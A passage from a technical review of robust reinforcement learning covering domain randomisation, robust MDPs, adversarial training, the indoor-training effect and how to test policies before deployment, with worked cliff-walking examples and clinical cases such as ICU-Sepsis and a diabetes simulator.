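*AgentRobustBench* (2026) describes the aim of training with noise as a distribution broad enough that the real system is unlikely to fall outside it. Adaptive versions widen the distribution as the agent improves. *AgentRobustBench* applies the method to software agents that call tools, using temporary tool errors in place of faulty motors.

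If the simulator drew a new slip rate between 0 and 0.01 at every step instead of once per episode, the effect would be the same as a constant rate of 0.005, so the agent would not train on a range of slip rates.

Domain randomisation has two weaknesses. The average performance it optimises depends on a range of simulator settings that the designer often guesses, and a policy that performs well on average can still fail disastrously on a few draws from that range.

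### The worst 5% of runs

Risk-sensitive objectives give bad outcomes more weight. A common one is the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst 5% of returns. The simplest training method runs 1,000 episodes, keeps the 50 with the lowest returns and adjusts the policy to raise their average.

On a floor with p = 0.01, nearly one edge crossing in ten ends in a fall, so the worst 5% of crossings are all falls and return about −108 on average. The detour returns −14 every time. When only the worst 5% of runs count, the detour becomes better at a slip rate of about 0.0002 instead of the usual 0.0043. The threshold is about 20 times lower because ignoring the other 95% of runs multiplies the weight of each fall by 20.

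The objective needs more data. At p = 0.0002, a thousand edge crossings contain only about two falls, so the estimate is very noisy where the decision is close. The objective also can't account for a danger that the simulator lacks. On a dry simulated floor, the worst 5% of edge crossings return −10, like all the others, so the robot takes the edge.

### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP replaces the single transition kernel with a set of possible kernels, the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy with the best return under the worst of them. The value of a state is then

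V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · min over P of E_P V(s') ]

where P ranges over the next-state distributions allowed for that state and action. Robust value iteration starts from any guess for V, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new V and repeats until the values stop changing. If each slip rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.01, the minimum puts as much probability as it can on the fall, so it picks 0.01.

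This procedure relies on an assumption called rectangularity, which is that the uncertainty sets for different states and actions are independent. The worst distribution for one square can then be found from the values of the neighbouring squares alone. Without independence, a choice at one square restricts the choices elsewhere, and the search has to consider the whole kernel at once. The general problem is NP-hard even for convex sets, as Abate, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain, so no efficient general method is known. (A weaker form allows links between the actions in one state. It stays tractable, but the best policy may then have to choose at random.)

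Independence also makes the method pessimistic, because it allows combinations that can't occur. Suppose a ten-step path has a cliff on the left for the first five steps and on the right for the last five. The whole floor tilts either left or right, the designer doesn't know which, and the robot slips downhill with probability 0.006 per step. Only five steps are dangerous either way, so the path returns −12.8 or −12.9, better than the −14 of a detour. With an independent set for each square, the floor can tilt left for the first half and right for the second. The path's value then falls to −15.6 and the robot takes the detour, which is worse than the path on both possible floors. The adversary in the prostate cancer study by Xie and colleagues had a similar freedom, and changed the tumour's growth every month.

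Abate and colleagues argue that planning for the most harmful wind at every moment can be too conservative, because wind doesn't respond to a drone's policy. Comparing worst cases can also fail to distinguish between policies. In one example, one action reaches a rewarding state with probability ξ and another with probability 2ξ, where ξ lies between 0 and 0.5. At ξ = 0 both are worthless, so the robust objective rates them equally, although the second is better for every other ξ. Abate and colleagues break such ties by choosing, among the policies with the best worst case, one that no other policy equals or beats in every case and beats in at least one. This takes little extra computation, but it doesn't help when the pessimistic policy alone has the best worst case, as on the tilted floor.

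### The cliff under each objective

The table shows the results of applying these objectives to the original cliff. Every slip is towards the edge, and the slip rate is drawn uniformly from a range once per crossing. The detour scores −14 in every row.

| What training maximises | Edge, slip rate 0 to 0.01 | Choice | Edge, slip rate 0 to 0.008 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with no slips | −10 | Edge | −10 | Edge |
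| Average return | −14.6 | Detour | −13.7 | Edge |
| Average of the worst 5% | −102.6 | Detour | −84.6 | Detour |
| Return at the worst slip rate | −19.1 | Detour | −17.4 | Detour |

With the wider range, the detour scores best under every objective that includes slips, but its lead under the average is only 0.6. Lowering the top of the range from 0.01 to 0.008 is enough to make the detour lose under the average. Few designers could justify one of these limits over the other, so a policy trained on the average can depend on an arbitrary setting.

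An unneeded detour on a dry floor loses 4, and the edge route on a floor with p = 0.1 loses 57.6. If those are the only two possibilities, the detour is better on average once the probability of the slippery floor exceeds 4/61.6, or 6.5%. Worst-case training ignores this probability, so its policy would take the detour even if the probability were one in a million.

Another option is to choose the route with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best route for the actual floor. If the slip rate can be as high as 0.01, the maximum regret is 5.1 for the edge and 4 for the detour, so the detour is better. If the slip rate can only reach 0.008, the edge's maximum regret falls to 3.4, so the edge is better.

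Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, measure regret against the policy already in use, π_B:

max over π of min over P of [ J(π, P) − J(π_B, P) ]

Petrik and colleagues' objective compares both returns under the same kernel. Suppose a robot now walks 12 steps along the edge, and a new policy needs only 10. For slip rates up to 0.01, the old policy returns between −12 and −22.7 and the new one between −10 and −19.1. The new policy is better by at least 2 at every slip rate in this range, so the objective accepts it. A common test rejects it because that test accepts a new policy only if its worst case beats the old one's best case.

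Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard even when the uncertainty sets are independent. The approximate algorithm treats the old policy's transitions as known exactly, which is reasonable if the data came from running that policy. The safety guarantee depends on the error limits it starts from, and it no longer holds if the true slip rate lies outside the uncertainty set.

### Trained adversaries

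Robust value iteration needs a list of states, which a robot with continuous positions and speeds doesn't have. A substitute is to train a second network, the adversary, that applies forces to make the agent fail. The two networks learn in turn, and the objective is

max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν)

where ν is the adversary's policy. The limit on its force plays the part of the uncertainty set. Too strong an adversary makes the task hopeless, and too weak a one teaches nothing. The agent may also learn to resist only the opponent it has met.

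*Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) tested two such methods on the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves to balance a pole. RARL trains a policy against one adversary, and RAP trains it against a population of them to avoid overfitting to one. The paper compared them with PPO and SAC, two standard algorithms, trained without disturbances. The tests applied white noise, single jolts, lasting pushes and repeating waves to the observations, to the actions, or as a force on the top of the pole.

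Training with adversaries, as RARL and RAP do, brought little benefit. RAP did best with white noise in the actions, and RARL was marginally ahead under a lasting push on the pole. PPO did best with strong white noise in the observations, and it stayed close to its ideal return under lasting action errors of up to 5 newtons. Under sawtooth waves, RARL and RAP failed more often than the standard algorithms.

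Additive noise barely changes the best control for a nearly upright pole, so robust training may have had little to improve. It had more to improve in Xie and colleagues' tumour model, where the dynamics themselves varied.

### Randomisation in current robotics

Much recent robotics work applies domain randomisation to the appearance and layout of a scene, and trains policies on demonstrations instead of by reinforcement learning. Its results are therefore more relevant to choosing how widely to randomise than to missing transition noise. The ball-balancing experiment by Muratore and colleagues is still closer to the problem of missing noise, because they randomised physical parameters, trained policies by reinforcement learning and tested them on real machines.

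*AffordSim* (2026) tested how the range of banana positions in training affected a real robot that had to put a banana on a plate. Its best policy succeeded in 1 of 10 trials when the position never varied in training. Success rose to 3 in 10 with a 10-centimetre range, 4 with 15 centimetres and 5 with 20, then fell to 4 with 30. The real banana varied only within 10 centimetres, so training beyond the real range seems to have helped up to a point. But a difference of one success in ten trials could easily be chance, and the number of demonstrations grew with the range, from 300 to 2,700, which may explain part of the gain.

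*ARSTAG* (September 2026) presents a system that generates robot training data. It removed one kind of randomisation at a time in a simulated screw-grasping task and tested each condition on 40 layouts.

| Kind removed | Success without that variation in the test: kept / removed | Success with that variation in the test: kept / removed |
|---|---|---|
| Control delays and errors in movement | 82.5% / 82.5% | 77.5% / 72.5% |
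| Table size and position, height of the robot's torso | 72.5% / 87.5% | 77.5% / 70.0% |
| Background | 72.5% / 87.5% | 77.5% / 0.0% |

It is beyond doubt that the policy is useless against a changed background if it was trained without background variation. The first row is the closest to transition noise, and its 5-point difference is two layouts out of 40. The 15-point drop from unneeded randomisation is six layouts, which is suggestive at best, though both rows show a drop.

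Designers can also choose how often to redraw the randomized values. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that changing backgrounds and camera positions every frame, rather than once per episode, improved real-world success by roughly 3–8%. Real cameras don't change position abruptly between frames, so the benefit probably comes from more varied images. This result doesn't justify redrawing a friction value or a patient's insulin sensitivity at every step, because that would remove the lasting differences a policy needs to detect.

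Broad randomisation can also devote most of the training to cases that don't matter. *Fail2Progress* (2025) instead generates simulated data around a real robot's past failures. In its own comparison, this gave an average success rate of 86%, compared with 48% for broadly randomising objects and surroundings. The method requires real failures first, which is acceptable when a robot is handling household objects but not when a policy is dosing insulin.

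### The Indoor-Training Effect

The methods so far assume that training with noise helps if the real system is noisy. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) found that in some games, agents trained without noise did better under noise than agents trained with it. The name compares these agents to tennis players who learn the basics better indoors, away from the wind.

Bono and colleagues wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, listed every reachable state and computed the full transition kernel T. They then changed each entry to

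T_δ(s' | s, a) = (N · T(s' | s, a) + δ) / (N + Σδ)

where N is the number of states and each δ is a normal random number with mean zero, drawn before each game. The setting was 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. For each game, one agent trained in the noisy version and another in the original, and both took their test in the noisy version. The agents used Q-learning or SARSA with a table of values and trained for 1,000 episodes, and each result averages 500 agents.

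On several Pac-Man grids, the agent trained without noise did consistently better than the one trained with it, at both noise levels and with both algorithms. In Pong and Breakout it did as well or better. A similar effect appeared without artificial noise, when Pac-Man agents trained against ordinary ghosts outscored agents trained against the teleporting ghosts used in the test. It is unclear how common the effect is. Bono and colleagues studied 60 variants, including games with no added noise, and report only that it occurred in "several cases". In others, the agent trained with noise did better.

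This noise is quite unlike a slip. As printed, the formula can produce negative probabilities. If the program sets those to zero, and 0.1 and 0.5 are standard deviations, the game jumps to a random state on about 4% of steps with low noise and 17% with high noise. The new state can be almost anywhere, whatever the agent did. Averaged over the draws, the kernel is then close to

(1 − ε) · T + ε · (uniform over all states)

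The uniform part adds the same amount to the value of every action, so it can't affect which action is best. The best policy is therefore the same as in the noise-free game with the discount factor multiplied by 1 − ε. With low noise, the factor drops from 0.9 to about 0.865, so an agent trained without noise learns nearly the right policy for the noisy game, and does so from less noisy data. This doesn't hold for the cliff, where the agent's route determines how much a slip lowers its return.

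Bono and colleagues offer an explanation based on exploration. They measured the share of state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried. The agent trained without noise tended to match or beat the noise-trained agent when this share was small and to lose when it was large, presumably because that agent had never seen parts of the game that mattered. This explains when training without noise does no harm, but not why training with noise should be worse. The reported correlations, 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong, also have the wrong sign for this explanation under the paper's definition of the reward gap, though the subtraction in that definition may be the wrong way round.

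### Noise during training on harder control tasks

Glossop and colleagues had found a similar result earlier. They trained PPO and RAP on the cart-pole with different amounts of white noise, then tested each policy at every noise level. Policies trained without noise nearly always did best, including in noisy tests.

Observation noise had the most extreme effect. Any amount of it in training reduced the return to almost zero at every test level. Action noise in training made little difference except at some high levels, where returns collapsed. Stronger random forces on the pole during training gradually lowered returns, except in the noisiest tests, where returns improved slightly. Doubling PPO's training from one to two million steps didn't restore the returns of policies trained with random forces. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agents couldn't learn the cart-pole and the noise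 at the same time.

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (October 2026) investigated plasticity loss as a possible cause inside the network. A network loses plasticity when it becomes less able to learn from new data. Random errors should average out over training if every sample counts equally, but a network that learns mostly from its early samples may keep their errors.

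Bordne and Biedenkapp measured plasticity by pausing training, adding random offsets to the network's current outputs and checking how much of the resulting error the network could remove in a fixed number of steps. They trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated bodies, a walker that runs, a four-legged runner and a walking humanoid, with five training runs per setting. Mild observation noise seriously harmed performance on the two harder tasks, while action noise mattered only at higher levels. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since a body's dynamics absorb part of the action noise.

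They then tried two remedies, resetting all the networks to random weights every 200,000 steps and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range. Averaged over the three tasks, resets beat plain SAC at every level of both kinds of noise, and under observation noise their advantage grew as the noise increased. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made results worse at all three levels of observation noise.

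Loss of plasticity explains only part of the damage. In most failed runs of the four-legged runner, the network had lost nearly all its plasticity, and noise made such losses more common. In the worst cases, the network's estimates of future reward also grew without limit, which Bordne and Biedenkapp consider the more serious failure. On the easy walker task, noise preserved plasticity. With the strongest observation noise, the humanoid did equally badly with every remedy.

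Bordne and Biedenkapp say they confirm the cart-pole finding, but their main results support only half of it. Those results show that agents learn badly under noise, but don't include agents trained without noise and then tested with it. The study also leaves out transition noise other than action noise, which Bordne and Biedenkapp acknowledge as a gap.

### What is best and what an agent can learn

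No policy can beat the best policy for a noisy environment in that environment. If an agent trained without noise wins there, the noise-trained agent can't have found the best policy. The loss of a trained policy, π̂, therefore has two parts:

loss = [ J_real(π*_real) − J_real(π*_sim) ] + [ J_real(π*_sim) − J_real(π̂) ]

The first bracket is the performance lost by ignoring noise, as in the cliff example. The second is the performance lost through imperfect learning. This second loss can be negative, as when SARSA's exploration keeps it away from the edge. Adding the right noise to the simulator reduces the first bracket to zero but can increase the second.

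This accounts for most of the conflicting results. The first bracket was probably small in the noisy grid games and on the cart-pole, so training with noise could bring little benefit and made learning worse. The first bracket is large beside the cliff and in the tumour model with varying dynamics. It was also large for Hausknecht and Stone's Atari agents, because a memorised sequence of actions fails once the game varies.

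The evidence that learning is the problem is fairly strong. PPO trained without noise coped well with white noise in its observations, so a good policy for the noisy cart-pole existed, but the agents trained with that noise did not find it. The resets leave the task, the noise and the best possible return unchanged, so any improvement they bring must come from better learning.

But more training may not help. It didn't on the cart-pole, and in Pac-Man the gap lasted until the learning curves levelled off. The grid agents may have settled on worse policies because their learning rate stayed at 0.05. At this constant rate, a value estimate keeps fluctuating, with a variance about 1/39 that of its targets. Random jumps between winning and losing positions make the targets vary a lot, so the fluctuations could easily hide the small benefit of eating a pellet.

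None of these studies measured the two brackets separately. Bono and colleagues had the complete kernel for every game, so they could have done so by using value iteration to compute the best possible return under noise. Without that comparison, the explanation is plausible but unproven.

It does suggest training the agent with little noise at first and adding more as it improves. Adaptive randomisation does this, and Go-Explore's two phases followed the same order. However, the agent may settle on the edge route first and later explore too little to leave it.

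### Copying an expert that sees everything

Another way to make learning easier is to split it into two stages. In a simulator, an expert policy can learn from the exact state, including positions and speeds that the real robot can't measure. A student policy that sees only camera images then learns to copy the expert's actions. This is usually faster than reinforcement learning from images, but Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found that motor noise reduces this advantage.

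Song and colleagues compared the two approaches on simulated walking and running tasks. The student copied the expert using DAgger, in which the student acts and the expert labels each situation with the action it would have taken. Without motor noise, DAgger reached the best final performance on all three tasks and took less computing time. They then added Gaussian noise to the motors of a humanoid and a dog, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. Reinforcement learning's lead over copying generally grew with the noise. Reinforcement learning also sometimes benefited from seeing more past frames, while copying did not.

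Their theory explains why. Suppose a sensor reports the wrong state 1% of the time. If the dynamics are deterministic, earlier readings and the robot's actions soon reveal its state, so the student has almost as much information as the expert. Noise in the motion makes old readings less informative. In the extreme case, when the state is completely reshuffled at every step, they are useless, and over 100 steps the student has a 63% chance of acting on at least one wrong state. More data can't fix this, because the expert's actions depend on information the student never gets. Reinforcement learning optimises the student's own return, so it can find actions that work despite the uncertainty.

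The best expert to copy may be one trained with more noise than the target has. Song and colleagues trained experts at noise levels from 0.1 to 0.5 for a target level of 0.2. Some experts trained above 0.2 produced better students than the expert trained at 0.2, by a large margin for the humanoid and a small one for the dog. The benefit disappeared when the target had no motor noise.

Excess noise hurt one of Jakobi's light-seeking robots but helped in the learned Doom game at a temperature of 1.15, perhaps by masking model errors. Song and colleagues explain the benefit differently, arguing that an expert trained with more noise acts more similarly in similar states, so a student that confuses two of those states makes a smaller mistake. For example, an expert that knows its exact position can walk along the edge of a cliff, but a student with a blurred view can't safely copy it. If the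 expert slipped more often in training, it would learn to walk farther from the edge, where the student's errors do less harm.

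## Tests that expose the gap before deployment

Training with noise helps in some tasks and hurts in others, so a designer has to test the finished policy whether or not it was trained with noise. The procedure below starts with tests in simulation and ends with tests on the real system.

| Step | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the policy and raise the noise from zero to beyond the estimated level | A policy that works only at the noise level of its training |
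| 2. Add kinds of noise absent from training | A policy that copes with independent pushes but not with gusts or delays |
| 3. Test on patients or parameter values that training never used | A policy that suits only its training patients |
| 4. Compare it with a simple rule and a policy trained with noise, on the same random draws | A learned policy that adds nothing, or that took the wrong route because the noise was missing |
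| 5. Report the worst runs and the harm as well as the mean | Rare disasters behind a good average |
| 6. Repeat the training with new seeds | A good result from one lucky training run |
| 7. Run the policy on live data without giving it control | Unexpected inputs, and a simulator that predicts too little variation |
| 8. Give it control in limited trials | Errors that appear only when the policy's own actions change the system |

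### Frozen and retrained policies

A frozen policy no longer learns, so it stays the same at every noise level. Many published noise tests instead train a new policy for each level, which measures how well a policy can learn under that noise rather than how an existing policy handles a change in noise. The cliff example with a 1% slip rate shows the difference.

| | Test without slips | Test with slips |
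|---|---|---|
| Trained without slips | −10 | −19.1 |
| Trained with slips | −14 | −14 |

The top row shows results for the policy trained without slips and then frozen. Slips lower its score by 9.1. Retraining for each floor gives −10 without slips and −14 with them, so slips seem to lower the score by only 4. The second comparison is useful to someone who plans to train with noise and wants to know how well the algorithm learns under it. Like the sticky-action scores for Atari and the *STORI* results, it doesn't predict how a policy trained without noise will perform once noise is present.

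A full grid of training and test levels allows both comparisons. *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) presents its cart-pole results as heat maps of such a grid.

### Raising the noise

The sweep has to go past the estimated noise level because the estimate may be too low. If a robot slips once in 500 logged steps, the estimated slip rate is 0.2%, but the 95% upper limit is about 0.95%. The edge route does better than the detour at 0.2% but much worse at 1%, so a sweep that stops at 0.2% would miss the reversal.

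Return alone can mislead. Glossop took cart-pole controllers trained without disturbances and raised each disturbance until they failed, with 25 runs per level. The score was an average over the steps of a run, and a run ended early if the controller failed. SAC sometimes outscored the other algorithms at high disturbance levels because it failed sooner. For example, a controller that earns 0.9 per step for 20 steps and then drops the pole scores 0.9, while one that keeps a wobbling pole up for all 250 steps at 0.7 per step scores only 0.7. Plotting the failure rate beside the return exposes the problem. Dividing by the full 250 steps also fixes it, since the first controller's score drops to 0.07. (Even 25 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of 11%.)

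The noise setting may also overstate the noise that reaches the system. *MSK-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling simulated human muscles, adds Gaussian noise to each action and then clips the result to the permitted range of −1 to 1. If a policy chooses 1, clipping cancels the noise in half the draws, and the rest only reduce the action. A policy that often uses extreme actions is therefore subject to less noise than one that uses moderate actions at the same setting, so it is worth recording the actions the simulator executed.

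Researchers who choose the noise levels after seeing the results can easily make a method look better than it is. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this for one of its two simulated robots by using the same changes in mass and friction as an earlier paper.

### Noise that training left out

A policy that withstands the noise it trained with can still fail under another kind. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 60 tasks in which a user can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment. The disturbance can be random or chosen by an adversary. It can also change the robot's body, for instance by lengthening its torso from 0.3 to 0.5, or its surroundings, for instance by adding wind. The user decides whether the disturbance changes at every step, once per episode or at some other interval. A test should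 cover both transition noise, which varies from step to step, and differences that last for a whole episode. Gu and colleagues found that existing algorithms often did poorly on hard tasks even with only one part of the system disturbed.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, added delays and tested 17 robust reinforcement-learning algorithms under 273 kinds and levels of disturbance. These algorithms did better on average than standard ones, but both groups got much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance an algorithm was meant to resist did not reliably predict where it did well. A designer therefore still needs to test a policy under changed dynamics, even if its training method was meant to handle them. An average over 273 settings also doesn't predict performance on one real floor, which has its own mixture of disturbances.

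According to *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), a set of tests for robot arms, robustness benchmarks normally set the outside conditions before the policy's first action. They can show whether a policy copes with unusual conditions, but not whether it copes with a sudden change during the task. *LIBERO-MAX* introduces such a change and compares the run with one that has no change. Both runs execute identical actions up to that point, so nothing earlier can explain a later difference.

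Results of such tests are often given as percentage losses. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) measures robustness by how much performance drops when the dynamics change, and reports drops of 62.4% and 78.9% for two competing methods on a simulated running task. Losses that large are clearly bad, but a small percentage loss isn't necessarily good. A policy whose score falls from 100 to 60 loses 40%, yet still performs far better than one that falls from 10 to 9. Like the reality gap, a percentage loss compares a policy only with itself, so the report should also include the actual scores.

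### New patients, not new episodes

A new episode with a patient used in training tests whether the policy copes with new meals or sensor errors, but not whether it works for other patients. To test that, the designer has to set whole patients aside before training. The designer also has to hold out some values of friction, mass and any other parameter that stays fixed during an episode.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, split 30 virtual patients from a published implementation of the FDA-approved UVA/Padova simulator into groups of 18 for training, 6 for deciding when to stop training and 6 for the final test. Each group had equal numbers of adults, adolescents and children. Using a separate group to decide when to stop matters because repeated checks during training also favor policies that suit the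 patients used in those checks.

Frost and colleagues ran 30 episodes for each test patient, or 180 in all, but that is still a sample of only six people. Suppose returns vary with a standard deviation of 20 between patients and 20 between episodes of the same patient. The standard error of the mean is then

√(20²/6 + 20²/180) ≈ 8.3

Running ten times as many episodes would reduce it only to about 8.2, but doubling the number of patients would reduce it to about 5.9. A policy that harmed none of six patients could still harm up to 39% of the population.

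### Lucky treatments in ICU-Sepsis

Patient records can mislead a policy just as a small set of virtual patients can. In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) turned the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients with sepsis into an MDP with 716 states and 25 combinations of drug and fluid doses. The reward is 1 if the patient survives, so the expected return is the survival rate. The transition probabilities are the frequencies in the records.

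Those frequencies are unreliable for rare treatments. Suppose a treatment has a true success rate of 78%. If doctors tried it 6 times, there is a 23% chance that it succeeded every time, and the simulator would then treat it as certain to work. With 21 attempts, the chance of a perfect record is 0.5%. An optimiser that searches 25 treatments in hundreds of states will find many treatments with lucky records, which is the same simulation optimisation bias with medical records as the random draws.

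Choudhary and colleagues tested the effect by changing how often a treatment had to appear in a given state before a policy could use it there.

| Policy | Survival, more than 5 appearances | Survival, more than 20 appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Doctors' choices, estimated from the records | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Best possible in the simulator | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Survival in the records was 0.77, so a rate of 0.96 would be an extraordinary medical advance. Most of the drop to 0.88 probably comes from removing treatments whose recorded results were good by chance, though some of the removed treatments may have been good.

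Choudhary and colleagues then disturbed both simulators by removing each permitted treatment with probability σ. A policy that chose a missing treatment received a random one from those that remained. They repeated this 32 times for each policy and raised σ from 0 to 1. A policy that depends on a few lucky treatments should do very badly whenever those treatments disappear. As they expected, the results varied more in the simulator with the lower threshold. But the best policy there also had a larger lead over random treatment, 0.22 compared with 0.10 in the other simulator, and a larger lead alone would produce more variation.

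A more direct test would be to build one simulator from half the patients, find the best policy in it, and score that policy in a second simulator built from the other half. Choudhary and colleagues left this out because they offer *ICU-Sepsis* for testing learning algorithms and warn against using it to guide treatment.

### A simple rule and the same random draws

In *ICU-Sepsis*, simulated patients survive as often under a random policy as under the doctors' policy, because the simulator replaces every rare treatment with a random common one and so allows hardly any bad decisions. Without the random policy for comparison, a learned policy that matched the doctors would look like an achievement. SARSA's survival rate of 0.79 is barely better than the random policy's.

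Testers also need a policy trained with noise to show how much better one could do. For a small MDP, value iteration on the full kernel gives the best possible result. In *ICU-Sepsis* that result is 0.88, so SARSA falls 0.09 short because it failed to learn a better policy, while PPO and DQN come close at 0.86.

A simple rule sometimes performs as well as a learned policy. In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, Sun, Tierney and colleagues (2025) used a week of records covering 184 patients to simulate a clinic that performs heart ultrasounds. Some patients arrived late or not at all, and examinations varied in length. A DQN policy did about as well as the best rule for assigning patients to rooms as they arrived, but it left more work unfinished at the end of the day. Sun and colleagues also raised the no-show rate from 10% to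 40% to test whether their conclusions depended on it.

Testers should run every policy on the same random draws, so that all of them face the same slips, gusts and patients. Suppose one policy fails in 5% of runs and another in 4%. With independent runs, testers need about 9,000 episodes per policy for a 90% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. With shared draws, they can ignore pairs in which both policies succeed or both fail. In the best case, the worse policy fails on every draw where the better one fails, and the outcomes differ in only 1% of pairs. Six differing pairs are enough if all go against the same policy, because that would happen only 3% of the time if the policies were equally good. About 930 pairs give a 90% chance of finding at least six, so pairing cuts the number of episodes per policy by about nine tenths.

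Giving both runs the same seed doesn't guarantee that the two robots meet the same gusts, because if one policy uses an extra random number, every later draw shifts. Each source of noise needs its own generator, with the draws numbered by time step. The method also helps less if the policies take different routes, since a slip that sends one robot over the edge may be harmless to a robot behind a wall.

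### Equal means and unequal failure rates

Suppose a delivery robot loses 100 points if it fails and also loses points for the energy it uses. A bold policy loses 10 points per run to energy and fails 5% of the time. A careful policy loses 14.9 points per run to energy and fails 0.1% of the time. Both have a mean return of −15 (−10 − 0.05 × 100 for the bold policy and −14.9 − 0.001 × 100 for the careful one).

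| Measure | Bold | Careful |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return | −15 | −15 |
| Failure rate | 5% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation | 21.8 | 3.2 |
| Mean of the worst 5% of runs | −110 | −16.9 |
| Median absolute deviation | 0 | 0 |

A long enough test can separate these policies by their failure counts, but no number of episodes can separate them by their mean scores. In a 20-episode test, the bold policy has a 36% chance of never failing, in which case it scores −10 and looks clearly better than the careful one. A tester needs 59 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing the bold policy fail at least once, and about 200 episodes per policy for a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference in failure rates. Pairing reduces that number by at most about 4% here, because the careful policy fails so seldom that the two can rarely fail together.

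Tests must be far longer when failure rates are lower. Distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% rate takes about 31,000 episodes per policy. That may be feasible in a fast simulator but is not feasible with real patients, which is one reason to do as much testing as possible in simulation.

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, studied policies with similar means and different spreads. Their example is a robot that cooks a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs otherwise, compared with one that cooks a decent breakfast every day. They propose ranking policies by

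mean return − α × spread

where α is larger for users who care more about consistency. They measure the spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between a run's return and the median return. This measure resists outliers, but in a safety test the outliers may be the failures. In the table above, at least 95% of runs with each policy have exactly the median return, so the measure is zero for both. It would also be zero for the egg-burning robot if its good breakfasts were all alike. The standard deviation or the mean of the worst 5% would be a better choice for safety.

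Flageat and colleagues tested policies on two simulated runners, with 10 training runs per algorithm and 256 test runs per policy. On the four-legged runner with random starting positions, SAC had a mean return of 7,269 and a spread of 1.70. Evolution strategies, which search by randomly changing the network's parameters, had a mean of 5,306 and a spread of 0.31. To prefer the steadier policy, a user would have to set α, the weight on spread, at about 1,400, which seems excessive when SAC's spread is less than a thousandth of its return. With noise in the actions, SAC's spread rose to 119 and that of evolution strategies to only 0.87, so an α of about 20 was enough. The researchers used the same noise in training and testing, so they measured consistency under familiar noise, not the effect of noise missing from the simulator.

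A failure rate counts only what the designer has defined as failure. *RoboPRO* (2026), a safety benchmark for household robots, tests awareness of obstacles separately, because a policy can have a high success rate and still be unsafe. In medicine, a useful measure is the share of patients who do worse under the policy than under ordinary treatment, as in the prostate cancer study by Xie and colleagues.

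### Repeating the training

Testing one trained network over thousands of episodes is little help in predicting how the next training run will turn out. If one run in ten produces a dangerous policy, there is a 59% chance that five runs will produce none, and a 35% chance that ten will. With 50 runs, as in the diabetes experiment by Frost and colleagues, the chance falls to 0.5%.

The choice of average can still hide bad runs. Frost and colleagues, like Flageat and colleagues, report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes comparisons between algorithms stable, but a dozen disastrous runs out of 50 would barely affect the result. The confidence intervals in the diabetes experiment also reflect differences between training runs, not between patients, because all 50 policies had the same six patients.

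Someone who plans to deploy a single network should test that network. Repeated training shows whether the method is dependable enough to reuse, for example after an update.

### A simulated trial of irregular timing

The main experiment by Frost and colleagues shows how a whole evaluation can go wrong when the data leave out one source of randomness, the timing of decisions. Doctors and nurses adjust treatment at irregular times, but researchers usually divide their records into equal blocks, often four hours long, and average what happened in each. Frost and colleagues found this kind of resampling in 43 of 50 studies of reinforcement learning from medical records. *ICU-Sepsis* also uses four-hour blocks.

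Grouping records into time blocks can make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose at 10:10 and raises the insulin at 10:24. Researchers often pair each block's treatment with the previous block's readings, to keep the treatment's effects out of the measurements that supposedly led to it. With one-hour blocks, the insulin increase then appears to respond to the glucose between 9:00 and 10:00, and the high reading appears to follow the increase.

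In the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin, more than 70% of such pairs came out reversed. That is about the expected rate, since the median delay after a high reading was 14 minutes, and two events 14 minutes apart fall in the same hour 77% of the time. They would fall in the same four-hour block 94% of the time.

To measure the effect on policies, Frost and colleagues changed the diabetes simulator so that each decision lasted a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. A competent but imperfect policy generated 10 million steps of data. They trained three algorithms on four versions of these data: the original, one cut into 10-minute decisions, and two averaged over blocks of two and four hours. Two were cautious forms of Q-learning, and the third imitated the recorded decisions. For the final test, they ran every trained policy with irregular timing on the six held-out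 patients.

When trained on data with the original timing, both forms of Q-learning clearly outperformed the policy that had generated the data. Every policy trained on four-hour blocks did worse than the data-generating policy, and up to 60% worse than the policies trained on the original data. When the imitating algorithm had learned from blocks, almost every episode ended early because glucose reached an extreme level.

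The size of the effect may not carry over to hospitals. The intervals were random and unrelated to the patient's condition, whereas a real doctor returns sooner to a patient who is getting worse. Frost and colleagues also point out that their simulated patients have fewer measurements than real ones, so the loss of detail may be more damaging in the simulation.

### Values estimated from past records

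Researchers who can't try a policy on patients often estimate its value from old records, a method called off-policy evaluation. Of the 50 studies in the review by Frost and colleagues, 45 relied on this method alone. Only three tested a policy in a prospective trial with people, and two used a simulator.

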